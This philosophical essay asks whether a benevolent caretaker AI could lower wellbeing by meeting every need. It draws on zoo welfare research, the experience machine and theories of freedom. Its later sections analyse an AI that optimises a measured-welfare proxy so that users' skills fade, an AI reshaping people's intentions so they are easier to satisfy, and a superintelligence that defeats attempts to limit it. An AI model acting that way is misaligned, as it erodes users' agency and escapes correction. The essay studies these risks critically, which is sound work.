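# Can a benevolent AI caretaker degrade wellbeing by providing for every need?

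## The question and the concepts it needs

Zoos, farms and laboratories give animals food, shelter and veterinary treatment, yet some of those animals still pace, fail to breed or withdraw. Animal welfare scientists now attribute this partly to how little the animals can choose or control. AI systems now raise the question of whether people could suffer similarly if all their needs were provided for.

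Zoo lions don't have to hunt for food, but they can still develop repetitive behaviour such as pacing. *Role of Personality in Behavioral Responses to New Environments*, a 2017 study, found that a group of Asiatic lionesses at Whipsnade Zoo in England spent 24% of the daytime on such behaviour. The share fell to 11% after they moved to an enclosure six times as large at London Zoo, where most of the remaining pacing followed a chain-link fence. Some people now have AI agents that provide for some of their needs. Caplan (2026), in *How I’m Using AI Agents*, describes assistants that book his train tickets, brief him on overnight email and act without waiting for a prompt. Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, writes that her agents keep her inbox near zero and her personal upkeep in order, and that she "could not feel less interesting". She had expected to spend the saved time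 on things she loves, but she sits in front of the television at ten at night, asking the agent for discounts. One blogger's mood is weak evidence, and her agents also got her out of the house more. A stronger version might plan her days, make her decisions and do her work.

A caretaker AI is a benevolent system, real or imagined, that meets people's needs for them. Measured welfare is the wellbeing a system can observe and optimise through measures such as ratings, reported satisfaction or health data. Could a caretaker AI that maximises measured welfare leave people worse off by providing for everything, and how would anyone notice?

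Fiction has depicted machine caretakers for more than a century. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) discusses several examples. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms while a Machine supplies food and medicine. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automated house ties the children's shoes. Richard Brautigan wrote a poem about "machines of loving grace" in 1967. Christian thinks true care includes helping people to stop needing it.

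### Four claims

The worry contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Felt harm is the claim that people feel worse without agency, which roughly means acting on one's own motives and goals and affecting what happens. For example, a carpenter who spends three weeks at a resort where the staff do everything might be bored and low by the fourth day. She loses none of her skill and can leave whenever she likes. If only feelings ultimately matter, her low mood is the only harm.

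The lost-capacity claim is that people become less able to act and cope unaided when someone or something does everything for them. For example, a man who has followed a navigation app around his own city for ten years might enjoy driving and be free to delete the app, but be unable to find the hospital without it.

Agency as an ingredient is the claim that agency is part of wellbeing even when nobody feels its loss. For example, a woman has always meant to write a history of her town, but an AI writes a good one for her. She is delighted, could still write such a book herself, and could have told the AI to stop. If the claim is true, her life still lacks something, because the achievement isn't hers. Achievement, skill and self-direction exist only if the person acts, so we can call such goods "agency-dependent flourishing".

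Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. For example, a potter might live under a ruler who could seize her workshop at any time but never will. She makes what she likes, improves every year and sleeps soundly, so none of the other three claims gives a reason to think her position is bad. Someone who thinks domination is bad in itself would still say her position is bad, because everything she has depends on the ruler's goodwill. Forster's character Kuno makes the same complaint about the Machine: "we cannot make it do our will now".

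These claims call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can study felt harm by asking people how they feel, and lost capacity by removing the help for a time and seeing what people can manage (a withdrawal test). Assessing domination requires finding out who could try to switch the system off and whether they would succeed. No survey or experiment can settle whether agency is part of wellbeing, because that is a dispute about what wellbeing is. The woman's case shows only that this claim could be true while the others are false. A high score on measured welfare is therefore some evidence against felt harm but has little bearing on the other claims.

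### Agency, choice and control

Zoo research provides careful definitions of choice and control. In *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, Englund and Cronin (2023) define choice as selecting from more than one alternative. They define control as the ability to produce desired results predictably, which depends on the link between what the animal does and what happens next.

An animal can have choice without control. If a monkey has two levers that each deliver food or nothing at random, it can choose between them, but no way of choosing will reliably get it fed. It would be no better off if both levers always delivered something it didn't want. Englund and Cronin call choice a main mechanism for gaining control, which allows for cases where choice doesn't give control. An animal can also have control with almost no choice, for example if it has a single button that always stops an unpleasant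 noise. Most researchers who study control have used set-ups like this, in which animals start or stop a stimulus.

Agency requires more than either. Englund and Cronin define it as an animal's ability to deal successfully with its surroundings beyond its immediate needs, by reaching goals, becoming more skilled, learning about the world and following plans. They hold that agency requires both control and challenge, where a challenge is a task that demands skill and attention but that the animal can manage. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, instead emphasise behaviour that is voluntary, self-generated and directed at a goal. Both definitions fit the rough one above, though Englund and Cronin's also includes success and growing skill.

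The distinctions matter because a good caretaker AI might give someone plenty of choice and a kind of control without her setting any of the goals or meeting any difficulty that calls for her own skill. It could offer her five dinners, five holidays and five careers, and reliably deliver whichever she picked. Counting her options or checking that the system fulfils her requests would not reveal what she lacked.

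Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, distinguish two ways agency may benefit an animal: indirectly, because the animal uses it to get things it likes, and directly, because exercising it feels good. Much of the question depends on this distinction, because a caretaker who knew an animal's preferences perfectly could supply the indirect benefits without the animal doing anything, but not the direct ones. As a sign of direct benefit, Browning and Veit point to contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even when it is freely available. In one study, maned wolves spent a lot of time searching for scattered food while the same food sat on a tray. Browning and Veit concede that hard-wired instinct or boredom might explain some of this. They also warn that animals can choose what they want now in ways that harm them later, for instance by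 overeating, so a caretaker who respects agency will sometimes have to limit it.

### How welfare science came to care about agency

The lionesses' pacing is an example of stereotypy, which is repeated, unvarying behaviour with no apparent function, seen mainly in captive animals. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyped behaviors*, give another example, pregnant sows in barren housing that bite the bars and chew with nothing in their mouths. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*, a 2023 review, reports a newer definition that doesn't require the behaviour to be unvarying and instead defines it by its cause, which may be frustration, repeated attempts to adapt, or a dysfunction of the central nervous system. Stereotypy is an imperfect sign of poor welfare, partly because some of it may help the animal cope.

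*Changes in Stereotypies*, a 2022 review, links the behaviour to environments in which animals have little control. It also reports that the stress hormone cortisol usually does not rise, because the underlying problems are long-term. A keeper who monitored only cortisol could therefore miss an animal that spends its day pacing along the fence, and an AI caretaker that relied on health data could make the same mistake.

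The usual remedy is enrichment, which means changing a captive animal's surroundings to give it more to do, choose or control. *Minding the Minds*, a 2024 review on marine mammals, reports that enrichment leads to more activity, more varied behaviour and less stereotypy, but that simply putting objects into an enclosure may bring no consistent, lasting benefit. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish active enrichment, such as food hidden in a tree, from passive enrichment, such as music that keepers play whether or not the animal wants it. By that distinction, a system that queues up endless pleasant entertainment provides passive enrichment, however well it matches the person's taste.

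For roughly the field's first fifteen years, animal welfare scientists studied almost nothing but negative states and their causes. The Five Domains Model, a framework for assessing an animal's welfare, began in 1994 as a way to grade the harm that research and teaching procedures did to animals. From the early 2000s scientists paid more attention to pleasure, interest and the sense of being in control, reasoning that a life without suffering is not necessarily a good one. Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020) updated the framework in *The 2020 Five Domains Model*. Its domains are nutrition, physical environment, health, behavioural interactions and mental state. An assessor uses evidence from the first four to infer the animal's probable mental state.

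The 2020 version renamed the fourth domain, previously "Behaviour", and tied it explicitly to agency, meaning whether the animal can pursue goals when it interacts with its surroundings, other animals and people. Mellor and colleagues give the example of a stabled horse on concentrated feed. The feed meets the horse's nutritional requirements, but the horse cannot spend long hours grazing, which it is strongly motivated to do. This is probably the closest case in the model to a person with a caretaker AI, because the horse gets the food it needs but loses the activity that used to provide it.

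Some advocates go further. Littlewood argues in *Challenge, choice, and control provide opportunities for animals*, a set of slides on the animal charity RSPCA Australia's website, that good food, surroundings and health can achieve "neutral overall welfare (at best)", and that choice, control and challenge have to supply the rest. This claim is stronger than the text of the 2020 model, which lists the pleasure of basking in the sun under physical environment. Littlewood and colleagues answer that some pleasures of this kind, such as quenching a thirst, are too brief to add up to a good life. That may not be true even of horses, and it would be a large assumption to make about people.

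Researchers also disagree about whether an animal benefits from options it never uses. Mellor and colleagues want assessors to count an opportunity as a benefit only when there is evidence that the animal uses it. Englund and Cronin suspect that unused options have value too. They cite a study by Ross in which polar bears with access to private dens showed less stereotypy and more social play, although they used the dens only 2% more of the time. The parallel question for people is whether they benefit from being able to switch off an AI caretaker if they never do so.

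*Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* (2023) observes that the model rests on a feelings-based view of welfare, so agency matters only through its effect on the animal's experience. Littlewood and colleagues seem to go further when they write that impeding agency is "in and of itself a welfare compromise". But they also define welfare as the animal's overall mental experience, and on that definition impeding agency compromises welfare only if it changes what the animal feels. Welfare science can therefore provide evidence of felt harm and, where it studies competence, of lost capacity, but it cannot show that agency is itself part of a good life.

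### Human needs and theories of wellbeing

Self-determination theory is the best-known psychological account of why agency matters to people. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (having close ties with others). The theory predicts discernible harm if any one of these needs goes unmet, whatever the person's culture.

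In this theory, Ryan and Deci use autonomy to mean acting with a full sense of volition and endorsement. They distinguish it from independence, so a person can be "autonomously dependent" on a partner. Englund and Cronin instead describe autonomy as the ability to exercise control, but someone who gladly hands her finances to an AI may lose control over them and still be autonomous in Ryan and Deci's sense. If the theory is right, a caretaker that people welcome seems more likely to undermine their competence than their autonomy, and it may also reduce relatedness if it replaces the help that people used to give one another.

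Psychologists can measure whether people's needs go unmet, but what makes a life good is a philosophical question. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit (1984).

- Hedonism says that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. If a hedonist is right, a caretaker AI that keeps people feeling good for life has done them no harm, a conclusion that the "experience machine" thought experiment puts under pressure.
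- Desire theories say that a life goes well when what the person wants comes about, with or without any feeling of satisfaction. A great deal then depends on the content of the desire. An AI can satisfy the wish that a garden be beautiful; it cannot satisfy, by doing the gardening, the wish to have made it so.
- Objective list theories say that some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common entries, and if agency or achievement belongs on the list, agency as an ingredient follows at once.

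The choice of theory also affects the choice of measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that many psychologists measure happiness through self-reports of contentment, and that they probably assume some kind of hedonism is correct when they do. An AI that optimised those reports would be relying on the same assumption.

### From animals to people

The step from a pacing lioness to a person with an AI is an analogy that needs testing. Englund and Cronin argue partly from people to animals. They reason that because psychologists regard autonomy and competence as innate human needs, and animals also evolved to act in unpredictable environments, animals should have these needs too. Citing the animals as proof about people would then be circular, unless the animal data support the conclusion without the premise about human needs.

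Captivity also differs from using an AI in that it removes space, company and any chance of leaving, as well as control. Most people who use an AI chose it, keep their friends and can stop. People can also endorse their own dependence after thinking about it. Long-range planning and goal-setting, which Littlewood and colleagues call aspirational agency, seem less prominent in other animals. People may therefore have more to lose from a caretaker that plans for them, or they may be better at finding new projects once the old chores are gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single theory of wellbeing fits both humans and other animals, though philosophers disagree about this.

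The analogy would be stronger if animals without control did worse in yoked experiments, in which two animals receive the same events but only one controls them. Food and space could not explain that difference. The analogy would be much stronger if people showed the same pattern, particularly people who had asked for the help and could refuse it, and if they recovered once they took the tasks back.

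The argument that providing for every need can degrade wellbeing would weaken if pacing depended on space or company and control made little difference. The lionesses' case can't settle this, because their new enclosure changed the amount of space along with everything else. The argument would also weaken if harm appeared only when help was imposed, or if people who handed their chores to an AI generally took up other difficult pursuits of their own.

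## Philosophical arguments about a life in which everything is provided

Philosophers have argued for half a century about imaginary lives in which people get what they want without doing anything for it. Their arguments bear mainly on domination and on whether agency is itself part of wellbeing.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact she floats in a tank. She picks her experiences in advance, and once inside she believes they are real. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

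1. If only the way life feels from the inside mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that made it feel better.
2. We would refuse, and we think we would have good reason to.
3. So something besides feeling matters to us.

Nozick suggested that we want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. Only the wish to do things is directly about agency.

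Premise 2 is partly a claim about what people would choose, so researchers have tested it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that about 84% of 79 first-year students preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry, about a third of those who refused the machine ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers in another study made such mistakes about as often as everyone else.

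A more serious objection is that people may prefer whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, argues that this status quo bias, along with risk aversion, may explain the refusals. In an earlier experiment, he reversed the story by telling participants that they had been living in a machine and could now unplug. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When they were really millionaires in Monaco, 50% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the prison result, which came from 24 people. That result is weak evidence of bias, because someone who cares a lot about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, but the reversed story makes the machine the status quo, so the same bias could be inflating the number who stay.

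Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now settle in one of them. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and about 55% of students thought he should choose the machine. Rowland replied in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that people can value reality and still think that much more pleasure outweighs it. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for him.

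Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a severe flaw. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. I think this answers most of the objection. The result can't show how much reality matters, because someone who gave it almost no weight would still make the same choice when it meant giving up nothing. Even a hedonist might make that choice in case hedonism is wrong.

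So people probably do value reality, and many would trade it for enough pleasure. But a caretaker AI wouldn't take reality away. The house it cleans and the friends it invites are real, but the person no longer does the cleaning or inviting herself. The surveys provide little evidence about how much people would mind that. In an earlier version of the Boris story, Weijers told students that people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and 60% chose the machine for Boris. When he changed the wording so that the decisions only felt autonomous, 55% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would accept the machine, 53% a pill that gave them pleasant experiences while they stayed in the world, and 89% a pill that made them function better. The last figure is consistent with people valuing doing things, though they might also want to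 function better for the pleasure it would bring.

Nozick also described a "result machine", which is much closer to a caretaker AI. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. He thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that we may want to do the living ourselves, in contact with reality. He didn't develop this into an argument, so the case for doing things oneself needs a separate defense.

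### Achievement and the freedom to pursue it

Suppose two women are equally happy for fifty years, and each sees the bridges she wanted built across her county. One designed the bridges herself, while the other asked an AI for them. The feelings and the bridges are the same in both lives, so if the engineer's life went better for her, achievement is part of wellbeing.

This comparison avoids a problem with some versions of the experience machine. The philosopher Roger Crisp compared a life of real discoveries and real love with a life in a machine that feels identical. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied that people may prefer the real life because it does more good for others. That is a moral reason, and it doesn't show that the real life is better for the person living it. Their reply doesn't apply here, because the bridges carry the same traffic in both cases and so benefit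 others equally.

A hedonist can still say that we admire the engineer's skill and mistake our admiration for a judgement about her wellbeing. Or we may doubt that the other woman is as happy, because in ordinary life hard work on something we care about is often satisfying. I find the engineer's life better even after allowing for both possibilities, but I don't know how to show that to someone who disagrees.

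The argument for the value of achievement also has limits. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen of an "athletic" picture of people, on which life is valuable only if they actively choose and work for most of what they have. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, thinks the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. It would be absurd to think a birthday present worthless because the recipient hadn't earned it. But achievement can be one good among several. In that case, a caretaker would do this kind of harm by leaving a person nothing she cared about to achieve, but not by doing her laundry.

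Sen is concerned with what people are able to do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sen's Capability Approach* compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but only the first has chosen not to eat. Pettit applies the same idea to good outcomes, arguing that someone whose health and good housing were imposed on her, regardless of what she wanted, is fortunate but lacks the capability that Sen values.

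Sen also separates a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning here her pursuit of all the goals she has reason to adopt, and he separates achieving either from being free to achieve it. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* sets these out as a grid, filled in here for a woman who wants to save a local wetland:

| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | She is healthy and rested | She could be healthy and rested if she chose |
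| Agency goals | The wetland survives | She can campaign to save it, even at a cost to her health |

A caretaker AI might do well on three of these and fail on the fourth, for example if it saved the wetland on its own and stopped her from campaigning because the campaign was making her ill. Sen argues in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* that neither the wellbeing perspective nor the agency perspective can be reduced to the other. If he is right, losing agency can be bad for reasons other than lost wellbeing. This supports the worry about caretakers, but it isn't quite the same as claiming that agency is part of wellbeing.

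Sen thinks people can be free without doing everything themselves. For example, he thinks doctors respect an unconscious patient's liberty when they withhold a treatment because they know she wouldn't have wanted it. Pettit explains this idea as "decisive preference", which means that what happens must depend on what the person prefers, even if someone else carries it out. An AI could pass this test if it booked a train for its user because she would have chosen that train herself.

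A caretaker that gives a person what she prefers leaves her free only if it would also have given her something else had she preferred that. Standard consumer theory holds that she loses nothing if every option except the one she would have chosen is removed, but Amartya Sen rejects this. A caretaker that predicted her choice perfectly and made everything else unavailable would satisfy her preference but still reduce her freedom.

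### When contented people may be missing something

Pettit defends this condition by arguing that if freedom only meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by coming to want to stay in prison. Jon Elster, a social theorist, called such changes "adaptive preferences". His example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who accept poor treatment because they have never had a real alternative.

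One argument that applies to a caretaker AI starts from the premise that people often come to want only what they can get. Someone whose wants have shrunk in this way may say she is satisfied even if she lacks something important. So if people are satisfied after twenty years with a caretaker, that is only weak evidence that they have lost nothing.

The status quo effect makes this more worrying. If people favour whichever life they already have, users who have lived with a caretaker for years might endorse it for the same reason that students today refuse the experience machine. Both responses would then be weak evidence about which life is better.

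But the argument doesn't show that contented people are badly off. A ninety-year-old woman who no longer wants to drive may have adapted to her poor eyesight without being worse off for it. To say that she is missing something, we need a standard for a good life other than her satisfaction, and a hedonist would say there is none beyond how she feels.

The other problem is political. If satisfied people can be wrong about their own lives, somebody has to decide when they are wrong, and a government or an AI could use the argument to overrule anyone. Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, gives the example of someone who keeps pursuing abusive relationships. Asked about her values, this person might say that she wants to be loved and protected by someone stronger, and acting on that answer would eventually damage her. Yet Perry also distrusts any project that begins by assuming people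 are too stupid or too evil to decide their own future. She would prefer a chatbot that asks a distressed man when he has felt this way before and helps him spot the pattern, without telling him what to do.

I think this response is roughly right. We can doubt a person's preference without overriding it, by letting her try an alternative and seeing whether she still wants what she has. A contented user who ran her own life for a few months and then gladly went back to the caretaker would be much better evidence than one who had never tried living without it.

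### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even if we were lucky. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which a person is unfree if she can do as she likes only because someone more powerful lets her. The argument can be set out like this:

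1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make.
2. Its power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them.
3. A superintelligent AI would have such power over people, and could defeat their attempts to limit it.
4. So it would dominate people and make them unfree, however well it treated them.

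Benevolence doesn't prevent domination, because domination depends on whether the AI could interfere, and benevolence affects only whether it will. Pettit's 2001 paper supports this with a case similar to the prisoner's, about a servant whose master constantly interferes in her life. If living by a master's favour counted as freedom, she could free herself by learning to flatter him or by coming to like him. That seems as wrong as saying that the prisoner frees himself by wanting to stay.

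Pettit holds that a government's power can be compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively challenge its decisions (contestability). The government must give them reasons they accept, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to check its power, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that carried out what people had decided could meet the same standard if they could stop it. Sparrow thinks nobody could stop a superintelligent one. He takes this premise from people who worry about superintelligence, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a system will ever exist.

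Sparrow thinks an AI would dominate us even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us, because it could still turn on us if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. On his view, we would be free only if the AI *couldn't* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and isn't sure that a system with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Making its motives unchangeable would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests were wrong.

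I find Sparrow's argument least convincing here. If an AI will certainly never want to do something, its ability to do it seems a weak reason to call people its slaves. But such a guarantee may be unobtainable, and without one the argument is much more persuasive, because people would have no remedy if the AI stopped being kind.

Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow also expects that people could not have this kind of relationship with a superintelligence, and that they might work to please it as dogs work to please their owners. People would feel this harm, so researchers could look for it. But users who trusted their caretaker completely might feel no anxiety, and then the objection would rest entirely on the inequality of power.

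Pettit says that how much someone depends on others' favour varies with how easily they can impose their will on her. Someone who can easily cancel her AI assistant and manage without it is hardly dominated by it. She would be more vulnerable to domination if her bank and her doctor dealt only with the assistant. Sparrow's conclusion is about freedom, and a further argument is needed to show that an unfree person has lower wellbeing. He also allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets.

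### The case for being looked after

Hedonists can object to a caretaker AI that makes people bored or anxious, and to one that leaves them helpless if the helplessness will later cause suffering. But they see no loss if the AI keeps people happy for life.

Hedonists also offer an explanation for why so many of us disagree with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matthew Silverstein's proposal that pleasure shaped even our desires for other things. According to the entry, the full version is speculative because it requires that pleasure drive all human motivation, and people who refuse the experience machine look like counterexamples. A weaker version, in which pleasure explains part of the preference against the machine, is more plausible.

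People who aren't hedonists can still defend the life of a happy pet. Many people depend on others for food, money or care, and nobody sensible thinks their lives are worthless. A long, happy life as an AI's pet would also be far better than death. Both points seem right to me, but they show only that the pet's life is worth living. It could still be worse than a life with more agency, just as a good life with few friends can be worth living and still lack something.

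*contact with reality*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests a middle position. It defends the possibility of caring about reality for its own sake, without claiming that anyone has to. If the same were true of doing things oneself, the same caretaker might greatly reduce the wellbeing of someone who cares about that without harming someone who doesn't.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if machines could do everything better. He points out that this would affect much more than paid work. A machine might be better than a parent at comforting her child, and exercise would have less point if a pill had the same effect. Bostrom thinks several sources of value could remain, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and goals that people adopt to have something to strive for.

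Even if an AI caretaker could perform any task, some goals would still require a person's own effort. A robot could put a golf ball in the hole, but that wouldn't help a golfer who wants to get it there with her own swing. People could also want things from one another that no machine can supply, such as a song that a friend wrote herself.

This is a good answer to the idea that purpose would disappear. It's less satisfying for someone who wants other people to need what she does, as a nurse might, because nobody depends on a golfer's success. The answer also depends on the caretaker being honest. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, aliens put a human couple on display and keep them busy managing fake investments that they believe are waiting for them on Earth. The couple enjoy the work and rejoice when they do well. Unlike the golfer, they don't know that their goal is artificial,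 and most people would think that something is missing from their success.

### Whether freedom matters to animals in itself

*Freedom and Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2021) includes Vonnegut's couple because philosophers have had much the same argument about zoos. Dale Jamieson asked readers to imagine an animal with at least as good a quality of life in a zoo as in the wild, and no other benefits from keeping it there. He expected most people to say it would still be morally better for the animal to be free.

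Browning and Veit reply that freedom might be valuable without being good *for the animal*, for example because we admire wildness or think it wrong to interfere. They think scientists should answer the welfare question by comparing captive animals with wild ones, and they warn against romanticizing the wild. Wild animals keep to territories that their neighbours enforce, eat what is in season, and avoid places where predators hunt. A good zoo removes some of these limits, which Browning and Veit compare to a lottery win that gives a person more time for what she enjoys. They add that the zoo then has to provide enjoyable things to do. A caretaker AI would also have to provide them.

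Freedom could still matter to animals beyond the food and space it brings if they enjoy being in control. Browning and Veit cite experiments in which monkeys with a light switch turned dim lights up and bright lights down, as if using the switch mattered more to them than the brightness. But the animals feel this benefit, and a zoo can provide it by giving them switches.

On a stronger view, freedom matters to an animal that can think of its life as its own to direct. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals can't form and revise their own idea of a good life, and so have no intrinsic interest in ultimate control over their lives. Browning and Veit largely agree, though they want more research on which species might be exceptions.

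They call the question essentially empirical, but that is true only if welfare is defined as they define it, as nothing but the animal's own experience. They reject the rival definition, on which a natural life is good in itself, partly because it would condemn captivity whatever the data showed. That is a reasonable objection from scientists who want to measure welfare, but it doesn't prove the definition wrong. Nozick made the related argument in 1974 that until we know what matters to people besides experience, and have checked that it doesn't apply to animals, we can't assume that only an animal's feelings limit what we may do to it.

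If Cochrane is right, the zoo analogy is incomplete. Even if every pacing lioness recovered once she had more to do, and all zoo animals were thriving, people in a caretaker's world could still lose something the animals never had, because people, unlike the animals, make plans for their lives.

### What data could settle

*Food and Freedom* (Sen, 1987) explains why evidence affects these disputes so differently. Someone who defends free markets because they produce more food may lose that defence if the markets turn out not to. Harvest figures can't refute someone who thinks people have a right to trade freely whatever the results, but she needs a fuller ethical argument.

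The claims that an AI caretaker causes felt harm or lost capacity are about effects, so data could refute them. Data could also show whether a particular AI dominates its users, but not whether domination is bad for someone who never suffers from it.

Surveys can show how many people share the intuition that agency is an ingredient of wellbeing, and whether they still hold it when the questions are better designed. Rowland's result modestly supports valuing reality, and a similar study could ask people about the two women and their bridges. If a large majority judged the engineer's life better, it would be harder to dismiss the intuition as peculiar to philosophers, though a hedonist could accept the results and still think the two lives were equally good.

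## How maximising measured welfare could reduce agency: models and simulations

A caretaker AI could reduce people's agency without malice and without malfunctioning. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The AI maximises measured welfare, and the measure leaves out agency.
2. Doing a task for someone scores better than helping her do it, because the AI makes fewer mistakes.
3. Her skill fades when she stops using it.
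4. She comes to want the things that the AI is good at supplying.

A person whose skills fade under an AI caretaker loses capacity. She may be content the whole time, so the rest of the argument matters mainly if agency is part of wellbeing.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a woman does her own paperwork and gets 80% of it right, while an AI would get 95% right. If she stops, she loses a fifth of her remaining skill each year.

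Suppose measured welfare is simply the share of her paperwork that comes out right. An AI that maximises it will do everything itself.

| | Measure under full provision | Her success rate without the AI | Drop in the measure if she took the task back |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| After 1 year | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| After 5 years | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| After 10 years | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

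The measure is 0.95 every year, so it doesn't show that she can no longer do her paperwork. The AI also has no reason to correct itself. If it reviewed its decision every year, the case for continuing would be stronger each time.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much it matters that she does things herself. Suppose her true wellbeing is

(1 − w) × (share of tasks that succeed) + w × (share of tasks that she makes succeed herself),

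where w is between 0 and 1. If she does everything, both shares are 0.8, so her wellbeing is 0.8 whatever w is. If the AI does everything, her wellbeing is 0.95 × (1 − w). Full provision is therefore better for her only if w is below about 0.16.

The AI could also check her work instead of doing it for her. Suppose checking raised her success rate to 90% and the successes still counted as hers. She would then be better off with checking than with full provision if w were above about 0.05. But the measure would still be higher under full provision (0.95 against 0.90), whatever the value of w.

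Waiting makes the loss harder to undo. If she took the paperwork back after ten years, her wellbeing would improve that same year only if w were above about 0.91. At lower values, she would have to accept lower wellbeing for some years while she relearned.

### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim for it directly. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, but *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits its best-known wording to Strathern (1997). The paper also notes that AI is especially exposed to the problem because training a model usually means optimising a metric.

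El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a way to tell them apart by considering only cases where the measure is above some threshold and tracking the average value of the goal as the threshold rises. If the average falls, the strong version holds. In some cases the goal keeps rising with the measure, and Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

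El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of maximising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If such gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors in the measure. A caretaker AI could have this problem if, for example, a few users gave absurdly high ratings for bad reasons.

But the woman's case is different, and in one way worse. Her measure has no random error, so more accurate data on her paperwork wouldn't help. The measure leaves out who did the work, and the action that raises it most, doing the paperwork for her, also takes away her part in the work.

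### How fast skill fades

The example assumes that she loses a fifth of her skill each year, but there is little evidence for any particular rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that unused skills fade, and cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. For instance, airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking that flying by hand requires. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), after using AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, people did worse without it. That seems too fast for forgetting, so lower persistence is probably a better explanation.

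*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), however, cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' skills. Surveys have linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, a survey at one point in time can't establish that anyone's skill declined. People who already found critical thinking difficult may simply use AI more.

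### The claim that alignment to intent depletes agency

Many AI safety researchers want AI systems to do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is not enough. They offer what they call the first formal definition of interactions with AI that preserve human agency, and define agency as the future availability of achievable goals that are good for the person.

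Mitelut and colleagues' main argument is that human intentions are partly a product of the world, including any AI in it. An AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions can therefore succeed by solving their problems or by making their intentions simpler. The researchers expect a powerful AI to simplify people's intentions, because simple and predictable people are easier to satisfy.

They also doubt that people would notice. According to one theory they discuss, a feeling of control arises when the result of an action matches the brain's prediction. Someone can use this feeling to judge whether she moved her own arm, but not where she got the idea of moving it. So a person could lose much of her influence over her life and still feel in charge.

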